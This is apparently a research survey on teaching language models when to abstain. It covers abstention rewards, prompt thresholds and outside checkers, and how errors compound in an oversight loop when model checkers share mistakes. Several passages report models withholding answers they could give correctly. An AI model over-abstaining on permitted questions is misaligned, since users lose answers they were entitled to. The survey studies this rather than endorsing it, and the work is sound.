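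This alone would stop the model from answering only the questions on which answering loses points. But it stops answering others too, because parameters shared by all questions partly determine whether it answers. Suppose two-thirds of the training questions are hard, with 20% right answers, and one-third are easy, with 90%. Answering scores an average of −0.6 on the hard questions and +0.8 on the easy ones, or −0.13 overall. The shared tendency to answer therefore falls, and the model stops answering the easy questions as well. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable score for each question would not collapse like this.

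Che and colleagues then produced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture on which answering everything lost points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When made to answer anyway, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy training questions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed by step 10, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. That was a single run, so it gives little idea of how often models recover.

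The training reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress, even as coverage disappears.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the size of the penalty. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 after step 3 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. In such groups, setting L = 9 to demand 90% confidence instead trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

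Wei and colleagues' success with three reward levels is compatible with this. They used a penalty of 1, so the cancelling made no difference, and their starting Llama model already got more questions right than wrong when it had documents to read.

### Getting enough abstentions, but not too many

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by giving the model practice first. In their first stage, half the questions use two reward levels, so that abstaining never beats a wrong answer. On the other half, the reward for abstaining depends on the rest of the group: −1 if any response is right and +1 if none is. The second stage uses this conditional reward for every question. On Natural Questions the results were:

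| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three levels | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three levels | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two stages | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

The two-stage method restores many right answers but also brings back wrong ones, and for Qwen the net score falls. Gao and colleagues rank it first on both models by a different measure, which penalises abstention more heavily. The conditional reward helps explain the extra errors. If a model is right 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one right answer. In those groups, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so there is no penalty for guessing instead of abstaining.

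Too little abstention at the start is also a problem, because training can reward only responses that the model produces. When Gao and colleagues used two reward levels for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems. Training used eight responses per problem, so about one problem in 400 would have an abstention among its responses. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

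Their remedy was to fine-tune the model first on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. It had learned to abstain, but it gave about half as many right answers as the model that never abstained. Random labels teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, and they also train it to withhold answers it knows.

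### Lost knowledge or lost attempts?

A forced-answer test, like the one Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, can separate lost knowledge from lost attempts if the model takes it before and after training. Suppose a model that always answers gets 60% right before training. Afterwards it gets 45% right when it is free to abstain and 58% when it must answer. Of the 15 points it lost, 2 are lost knowledge and 13 are lost attempts:

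60 − 45 = (60 − 58) + (58 − 45).

The difference matters because when a model declines to answer, a user can recover the attempt by asking again, insisting on an answer or trying another model. None of these restores knowledge that training has damaged in the original model. In Che and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the loss came from fewer attempts, since the model retained the knowledge to answer the questions it had stopped answering.

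Wei and colleagues' results on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, show the other kind of loss. Before training, the model got 83.0% right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers to CRAG's factual questions, it got 16.3% right and 83.7% wrong. It never abstained, so the whole fall was a loss of ability. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right. Only 27% of the answers it did give were right, which suggests that its mathematical ability had fallen too and that over-abstention doesn't explain the whole drop. Without a forced-answer test, the two losses can't be separated.

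Repeating a question after the model abstains is a gentler test than forcing an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with the puzzle model trained with L = 1, allowing up to 64 attempts in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So 15 of the 19 points that turned into answers were correct, well above the 50% at which the rule favors answering. The model could solve most of the puzzles it had declined. But it could still choose the attempt on which it answered, so a strict forced-answer test might give a lower figure.

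In the strict test, an instruction always to answer measures the loss in accuracy only if the model obeys it, and the new wording may itself change how well the model answers. Che and colleagues made it easier to force an answer by having the model's first token commit it to either answering or refusing.

### One question and ten updates

Training on very little data can greatly change when a model abstains, if the model can already identify the questions it shouldn't answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single question, which asked for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gave the price per minute only for the time after the sixteenth minute.

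The teacher is a frozen copy of the model being trained, with an extra instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest. The model being trained doesn't see this instruction. It writes 32 responses, and the teacher assigns probabilities to each possible next token at every point in them. An update then moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Li and Gu repeated this ten times, without telling the model whether the question had an answer.

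They tested Qwen3-4B on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in mathematics, history and science:

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
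| Trained on 672 unanswerable questions | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the payphone question alone worked better than training on the mixed set of 1,120 questions, mainly because the answerable questions in that set contributed little. Training on the set of 672 unanswerable questions worked nearly as well as training on the payphone question and caused fewer needless abstentions.

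Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points, or about 12 questions. The model now abstained on about 11 answerable questions, so these abstentions could account for nearly all of the fall, though only a test that required the model to answer every question would confirm this.

When Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained on the otherwise identical question, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 45.8%, so the omission was essential. The training mostly taught the model to act on problems it already identified. Before training, the model's written reasoning identified a problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those. After training, it identified a problem in 356 and gave an unsupported answer to only 16.

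This limits what the method can do about ordinary ignorance. The model can detect a missing price from the question itself, but it may not be able to distinguish a false belief about someone's birthday from a true one. If the instructed copy can't distinguish them either, the model can't learn to do so from the copy's answers.

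## Should the model decide to abstain, or a threshold outside it?

Most of the training methods above try to train the model itself to answer "I don't know" at the right moments. A designer can instead let the model answer every question and add a separate rejector, which shows the user only the answers whose estimated chance of being right is above a threshold.

Designers of ordinary classifiers faced the same choice. They could add an extra class for abstaining, or keep the usual classes and abstain when the highest score was low. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes an extra-class method that gives a fixed reward for abstaining but has no explicit way to steer abstention towards harder examples. It also cites a 2023 objection that training with the extra class can overfit the easy examples. The researchers who raised it used the classifier's ordinary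 scores to decide when to abstain, and got better results at every coverage level on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that ordinary confidence scores have a weakness too, because they depend on the scale of the classifier's raw outputs. Suppose the raw outputs for three classes are 2, 1 and −10 on one input and 2, 0.5 and 0.5 on another. Converted to probabilities, the top classes get 0.73 and 0.69, so the classifier abstains on the second input before the first. Doubling all the raw outputs leaves the chosen classes unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.91, so the classifier now abstains on the first input before the second.

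### How much the wording matters

The easiest way to let a language model decide when to abstain is to state the rule in the prompt. Moon tested whether small open models follow such a rule. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages in the training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions were short factual ones from TriviaQA and PopQA.

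The prompt stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, which gives t points for an abstention. In half the runs Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

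At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on only 38 to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

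Most of the other changes of wording that Moon tried, all at t = 0.75, also moved abstention by more than raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 did:

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain" (paraphrased) | 10% |
| The original rule | 20% |
| The same rule as points, with a penalty of 3 for errors | 24% |
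| The same rule as points, with 0.75 for "I don't know" | 35% |
| No threshold, only a request to say "I don't know" when that is so | 55% |
| The original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The four prompts that give the exact words to use when abstaining produced the four highest abstention rates. The "I abstain" line also rules out longer replies, and Moon's results can't separate the two effects. But asking for a short reply lowered abstention, so brevity alone doesn't explain the increase.

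### Testing whether the model applies a threshold

A model's abstention rate doesn't show whether it follows the rule, because nobody can observe the probability it is supposed to compare with t. Moon's consistency test avoids this problem. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.9, no fixed belief fits both decisions, because the rule would require its probability of being right to be at most 0.5 and also above 0.9.

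Without the "I abstain" line, such reversals affected 30 to 40% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and under 9% for the others. Random variation, or a belief that shifts with the wording, could produce some of these reversals. The low figures are weaker evidence of compliance than they look, because a model that answers every question never reverses a decision. OLMo 2, which had the fewest reversals, abstained on only about 3 to 5% of questions.

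Reversals were rare with the line. The released version of OLMo 3 declined to answer almost every question, which would be consistent if it assigned nearly every answer less than an even chance of being correct. When Moon made it answer the 483 questions this applied to, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers.

Perhaps the models would follow the rule if they were told how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this by giving the model its own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and the scoring rule, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. At 20% or 95%, changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 shouldn't change the decision.

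Moon scored models on how much the threshold changed the decision where it should, minus how much it changed the decision where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model that ignores it scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, which is very low even on this strict scale, where a model that puts the boundary in the right place but switches gradually could score only about 0.22.

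When the prompt contained only the numbers and no question, the average was 0.182, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. So some of these models can compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but they mostly don't when the prompt includes their own answer. One reason may be that they don't rely on the stated probability alone. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, but its decisions still barely followed the threshold.

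### Internal confidence does affect abstention

A model's decision to abstain can still be related to its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a test with four options per question. They recorded the probability that each model gave its chosen option, then asked the same questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained about 12 percentage points less often when that probability was 0.1 higher. The probability predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did, and results for three other models were similar.

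To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They took the model's average internal activations on questions where it was confident and subtracted the average on questions where it was not. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions makes the model more confident, and subtracting it makes the model less confident. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

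That is good evidence that confidence drives abstention, but the resulting decisions were not especially accurate. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. If its answers were otherwise the same in both conditions, about 60% of those it withheld would have been correct. The prompt may have encouraged it to abstain by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

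One possible cause is that the models base their decision to abstain partly on poor evidence. Each model's stated confidence in its answer predicted abstention even after accounting for the probabilities of the options. But stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than those probabilities did.

Kumaran and colleagues also stated thresholds from 0 to 100% in the prompt. Unlike Moon's models, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold as written. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance, so a model that applied the 10% threshold as written would never abstain.

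Gemma almost never abstained with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of that prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but the researchers had to search for a wording that made it do so.

### When every option is wrong

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found the same sensitivity to wording in more recent commercial models. They deleted the correct option from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics problems. The model could pick one of the remaining nine options or output "ABSTAIN". To exclude problems that a model couldn't do, they looked at those it had solved in every run when the correct option was present.

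Even when instructed to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the problems it could solve, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%. Kim and Jung varied the instructions for six other models. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31% of the problems it could solve when the prompt gave only the points, and on 9% when the prompt also included a statement that there might be no valid option. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 76% and 46%.

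Changing the penalty for a wrong pick from 0.5 to 2 points moved these rates by at most 1.5 points. This resembles Moon's result but is weaker evidence that models ignore the penalty. A correct answer would have earned 4 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering rose only from 11% to 33%. And a model that has worked out the answer and can't find it in the list should abstain whatever the penalty. The remaining errors seem to come from failing to reject the list, which a larger penalty doesn't help with.

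### Training the threshold into the model

Training might make a small model apply a threshold if prompts can't. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For each question, Moon estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right. The training target was the answer if that estimate exceeded the threshold in the prompt, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon trained one version with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares their coverage on new questions with that of an outside threshold on the same model.

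| Threshold in the prompt | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds fixed the order and almost eliminated reversals on individual questions, but it also used 50% more training examples, and Moon ran it only once. This version's decisions at a new threshold still didn't match the intended rule for that threshold any better than the rule for a neighbouring one. At 0.75, neither version clearly beat the always-abstain baseline.

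The learned behaviour was also fragile. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at 0.75 from 1% to about 93% in the version trained on two thresholds, with a similar effect in the version trained on four. The training hadn't damaged the model's knowledge, since its accuracy when forced to answer didn't fall.

This was one training method on one model. On Qwen2.5-7B, with a 3-point penalty for each error, the two-threshold version scored 0.09 per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, while the untrained model scored −0.05. That was a single run on 500 questions, but it is enough to rule out the conclusion that such training can't work.

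Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried reinforcement learning on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Their rewards had three levels, like those in the previous section, but depended on the threshold t: 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK". They compared four training variants, running each three times. On TriviaQA, at thresholds the model hadn't trained on, the best variant scored barely higher than always abstaining would, and the other three scored lower than that. The ranking of the variants changed from run to run.

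Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 points. It did so even in a variant whose reward ignored the threshold in the prompt. Part of the difficulty lies in how this training uses the reward, which it compares with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which three are right, and never abstains. A right answer earns 1 − t, and the other seven average 2/7 − t, so the training signal is

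(1 − t) − (2/7 − t) = 5/7.

For a wrong answer, the reward minus the group mean is −t − (3/7 − t) = −3/7. The threshold t cancels for both right and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing about it from this question. It can learn about t only from groups in which it sometimes abstains.

### Setting the threshold outside

An outside threshold needs a probability for each answer. To get one, Moon first told the model never to abstain. Then, in a fresh conversation, Moon gave the model the question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true" became the raw score.

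These raw scores were far too high to use directly. With a threshold of 0.75 on the raw score, the 12 checkpoints did worse on average than always abstaining. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to measure how often answers with a given raw score were right, and replaced the score with that frequency. A raw score of 0.95, for example, might become 0.60.

With this design, coverage can't rise when the threshold rises, so the reversals found by the consistency test can't happen. The next table compares the design with the "I abstain" line, again averaging over the 12 checkpoints. The last column gives the points gained per 100 questions under the prompt's scoring rule, compared with always abstaining.

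| t | Coverage: "I abstain" line / outside | Accuracy when answering | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 2.5 / 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.8 / 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.5 / 0.1 |

At t = 0.5, the outside threshold was clearly better for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods abstained on almost every question. The advantage at 0.5 came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the answers selected using the outside scores weren't clearly better. The prompted models seem to have chosen reasonable questions to answer but answered far too few.

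In this comparison, the labelled questions used to adjust the scores came from the same sets as the test questions. Moon also adjusted the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, where the questions differ in topic, difficulty and the fame of their subjects. At t = 0.75 the system answered 29% of the questions and got only about 52% of those right. It scored 6.6 points per 100 questions lower than always abstaining, and 7.1 lower than the "I abstain" line. The answers were ranked just as they would have been with the right adjustment, but the cut-off was in the wrong place, because a score that meant a 75% chance of being right on TriviaQA meant a much lower chance on PopQA.

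When scores were adjusted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA instead, the outside threshold erred toward caution. It still beat the "I abstain" line by about 10 points per 100 questions at 0.5 and roughly equalled it at 0.75. A designer who must use labelled questions from another dataset would do better to choose harder ones.

### Training a separate checker

Moon's scores came from a model judging its own answers without being trained to do so. Terven and colleagues tested whether a trained checker would do better. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, marked each answer right or wrong against a list of accepted answers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model to predict the marks. They compared this checker with a filter that used the original model's true-or-false judgement. Both chose among the same answers, and both used 500 further TriviaQA questions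 to turn their scores into probabilities.

Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the checker, while the share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Results differed greatly between the two thresholds. The last column uses the same points as the table above.

| Questions | t | Coverage: filter / checker | Share of answers wrong | Gain over always abstaining |
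|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% / 41% | 23% / 16% | 4.8 / 7.7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% / 21% | 0% / 11% | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% / 15% | 63% / 46% | −6.0 / −1.6 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% / 4% | 100% / 34% | −0.2 / −0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the checker and the filter answered about the same number of TriviaQA questions, and the checker made fewer mistakes. At 0.85, the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers, so nearly all of the checker's extra coverage comes from that threshold.

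The checker ranked answers better than Moon's approach did, an improvement that better calibration couldn't have produced. Given one right and one wrong TriviaQA answer, it scored the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model's judgement. Terven and colleagues also used the checker's training labels to fit a simple formula to the original scores, but this gave no improvement over the filter, so the labels were useful only because the checker could learn from the questions and answers themselves.

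The problem of moving to new questions recurs on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The checker still ranked answers better than the filter did, but it scored lower than always abstaining at both thresholds. Some of that shortfall is due to grading errors. In a sample of 150 responses, a human reviewer found 40 that the automatic comparison had wrongly marked as errors, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting the sampled answers brought the checker's average on NQ-Open to −0.4 points per 100 questions, which is too close to zero to tell whether it is really negative.

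On TriviaQA, the checker gained an average of 4.2 points per 100 questions, the filter 2.4, and the best reinforcement-learning variant 0.9. The comparison is uneven because the checker trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning on 504, although each reinforcement-learning run took about three times as long. A better reinforcement-learning recipe might well close the gap. But the plain filter also beat all four reinforcement-learning variants, and it needed only 500 labelled questions and didn't require training the model.

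### Choosing between the designs

For short factual questions and models of this size, the outside threshold looks like the better default if the designer has a set of labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask. The designer can also change the threshold t without a new prompt or further training.

A threshold outside the model requires a second query to score each answer and enough labels for the adjustment. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon found that with 100 labelled questions the system scored worse on average than always abstaining, while with 200 it scored slightly better. The threshold also needs new labels when the questions change. Without suitable labels, the "I abstain" line is a reasonable choice at high thresholds, since it makes a model very cautious, and excessive caution does little harm when errors are heavily penalised.

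An advantage of having the model abstain is that the abstention is part of its output, so any later step can use it. In the 2018 loop, the overseer needed to see "?" in reply to its sub-questions. A threshold outside the learner could supply the "?", but it would have to score every sub-answer. It would also have to score every step of an agent that takes twenty steps before reporting a result, because checking only the final answer would be too late if the agent had acted on a guess at step three.

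A later step can use an abstention only if it can recognise one. With the scoring rule alone, the model explicitly abstained in the first sentence of about 13% of replies in Moon's main experiment. In another 8%, it gave no answer but never clearly said so. A program searching for "I don't know" would have treated those replies as answers. The "I abstain" line almost eliminated these cases, so it may be worth including even where the final decision depends on an outside threshold. The two designs are easy to combine by withholding an answer if either the model abstains or the score is too low, as Terven and colleagues' filters did.

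### Why larger models may differ

Moon's 12 checkpoints got only 35 to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so at a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9 they had few answers worth giving. Frontier models can answer many more questions correctly. They also respond more to the threshold. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment mostly abstained more as it rose, whereas none of the four released models in Moon's study abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75 on a similar set of questions.

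Size made a difference within Moon's study too. In all three families with two sizes to compare, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. The two largest models, with 32 billion parameters, also weaken the case for an outside threshold. At t = 0.75, where always abstaining scores 0.750, the results were:

| Model | Rule in the prompt | Rule plus "I abstain" line | Outside threshold |
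|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.826 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.734 | 0.785 | 0.757 |

For each model, one of the two prompts did at least as well as the outside threshold, but the better prompt differed between the models. These are single estimates from 500 questions, with the models run at reduced numerical precision, so they only suggest a trend.

An outside check can still help a frontier model. Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check did so even when the prompt stated the rule. It needs no labelled questions, but it gives a yes or no instead of a probability, so a designer can't tune it to a particular threshold.

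## How far can "I don't know" answers contain an overseer's mistakes?

A mistake in an answer that goes straight to a user does harm once. When answers become parts of labels for harder questions, as in the 2018 loop, one mistake can make every label that depends on it wrong. Answering "?" can keep a mistake out of later labels, but only if someone notices the mistake, and every "?" leaves a question unanswered.

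### How errors multiply

Suppose an overseer builds each label out of k sub-answers. Each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a single wrong one makes the whole label wrong. All k are right with probability (1 − e)^k, so the share of wrong labels is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

With e = 0.05 and k = 3, that is 14.3%.

A consistency check can catch a share d of the failed labels and turn them into don't-know labels ("?"). With d = 0.8, 2.9% of the labels are wrong and 11.4% are "?". The share of right labels stays at 85.7%, because the check doesn't correct the failures it catches.

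If the learner copies these labels perfectly, they become the sub-answers for the next step. Suppose too that any "?" among the sub-answers forces a "?" above. Three steps then give:

| Step | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | "?", with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 74.6% |

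Without the check, three in four labels are wrong by the third step. With it, wrong labels become less common, falling from 3.2% to 1.2% even when "I don't know" labels are excluded from the total.

"I don't know" answers can keep an overseer's mistakes from growing only if the check catches enough failures. Suppose a small share f of the substantive sub-answers is wrong, each label relies on k of them, and the check catches a share d of the failures. The share of wrong answers at the next step is then about k(1 − d)f. Errors die out if k(1 − d) is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the check must catch more than 1 − 1/k of the failures, which is about 67% for three sub-answers and 90% for ten. A real learner also adds its own mistakes when it copies labels, so even when the check catches enough, the share would settle at some low level instead of reaching zero.

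Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this compounding. In their permutation task, H works out the effect of 2k shuffles by asking X about k shuffles twice, so both replies have to be right. The labels at each depth were slightly less accurate than X's own answers one depth lower, and X was in turn less accurate than the labels it imitated. The losses stayed manageable because X's error rate, e, fell towards zero on the easiest questions first, and the improvement then spread to harder ones.

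### The price in coverage

In the table above, the system with the check answers only a quarter of the questions by the third step. Abstentions compound in the same way as errors do. If the bottom level has coverage C, each step uses k sub-answers, and any "?" forces another, coverage after n steps is C^(kⁿ). Starting at 90% with two sub-answers per step, and with no new "?" from failed checks, it goes:

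| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |

After five steps a label rests on 32 bottom-level answers, and the chance that none of them is "?" is 0.9³², or 3.4%.

This case is pessimistic because the abstentions are scattered at random. If most of them instead cluster in a few badly documented topics, many labels will contain several abstentions and many more will contain none. In the extreme case, where a label's 32 answers are either all available or all missing, coverage stays at 90%.

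### Retries and alternative routes

An overseer can see which labels are "?" and try them again, which isn't possible with unnoticed errors. In the first example, 85.7% of labels are right, 2.9% are wrong and 11.4% are "?". If each "?" label is built once more from fresh sub-answers, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the result is 95.5% right, 3.2% wrong and 1.3% "?". With these retries, the check begins to produce right labels. It also lets through slightly more wrong ones, since each retry is another chance for an error to go unnoticed.

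Retries have a large effect on coverage. If every sub-answer gets one independent retry at every step, two sub-answers per step turn a coverage of c into

[1 − (1 − c)²]².

Starting from 90%, coverage now rises to 98% after one step and above 99.9% after two. Coverage climbs towards 100% from any starting point above about 38%, but still collapses if it starts lower.

Independence between retries is a strong assumption, though. A learner that can't yet find the distance from B to D will probably answer "?" however often H asks. If the learner abstains on 10% of the bottom-level questions and half of those abstentions are permanent, even unlimited retries there leave 95% coverage, which falls to 19% after five steps. In that case, it helps to train the learner further before the loop returns to the question, or to find a different route to the answer.

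The 2018 shortest-path program had a bit of both, with its second candidate for the first point on a path and its fallback to a random neighbour. But an alternative route can also introduce errors. In the earlier network, the distance from A to D is 3 through B and 4 through E, so an overseer that got "?" for B and used E instead would answer 4, which is wrong. Alternative routes are safest when every sound route must give the same result, as with the question of where a film's director was born. A second route can then serve as a backup if the first fails, and otherwise as a check on its answer.

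### Copies that agree on the same mistake

The calculation so far treats d as fixed and errors as independent. Both assumptions fail if the check consists of asking another copy of the same model.

A check that compares two samples of a model's answer, like the one Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, can catch mistakes that vary between samples but not those the model consistently repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people who each put a set of hard questions to a model, asking every question 50 times. The sets partly overlapped. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When told to reason step by step, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini was wrong in 28% of cases with the same level of agreement. Some of the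 agreement arose because the models favoured options by their position in the list. These models date from 2025, and a newer one would get more of the questions right, but the check would still miss any mistakes it consistently repeated.

Using a different model as the checker helps to the extent that it errs on different questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

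p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. Their disagreements then expose 90% of the better checker's errors. In the worst case, the weaker checker repeats every mistake the better one makes, so both accept 5% of false claims and their disagreements expose none of the better checker's errors.

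Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their written verdicts. With that correlation, the formula gives a 2.1% chance that both checkers are wrong, so disagreement would expose only 57% of the better checker's errors. In the earlier model, this lowers d from 0.90 to 0.57, below the 0.67 needed to contain errors with three sub-answers per label.

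They also measured how many errors a logical check can catch. The models judged pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must have made a mistake, and the check can detect it without knowing the right answer. But the check misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. Depending on the test, the check caught between 30 and 78% of the errors that two models' verdicts shared. The d = 0.8 in the worked example is therefore optimistic for this type of check.

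### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the broadest measurement. It covers over 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of rating job applicants. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

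| Measurement | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option (Kim and colleagues, HELM) | 60% | 33% |
| The same, with up to ten options (Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face) | 42% | 13% |
| All nine judges are wrong (Kohli) | 5.1% | Under 0.1% |
| A unanimous verdict is right (Kohli) | 90.9% | 99.99% |

Some of this overlap would occur among human judges too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people disagree on many of Kohli's sentence pairs. But shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or about 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

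Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges count as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) votes. Nine judges with φ = 0.39 count as about 2.2, and by the same formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3% right against 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting gives no way to tell which one.

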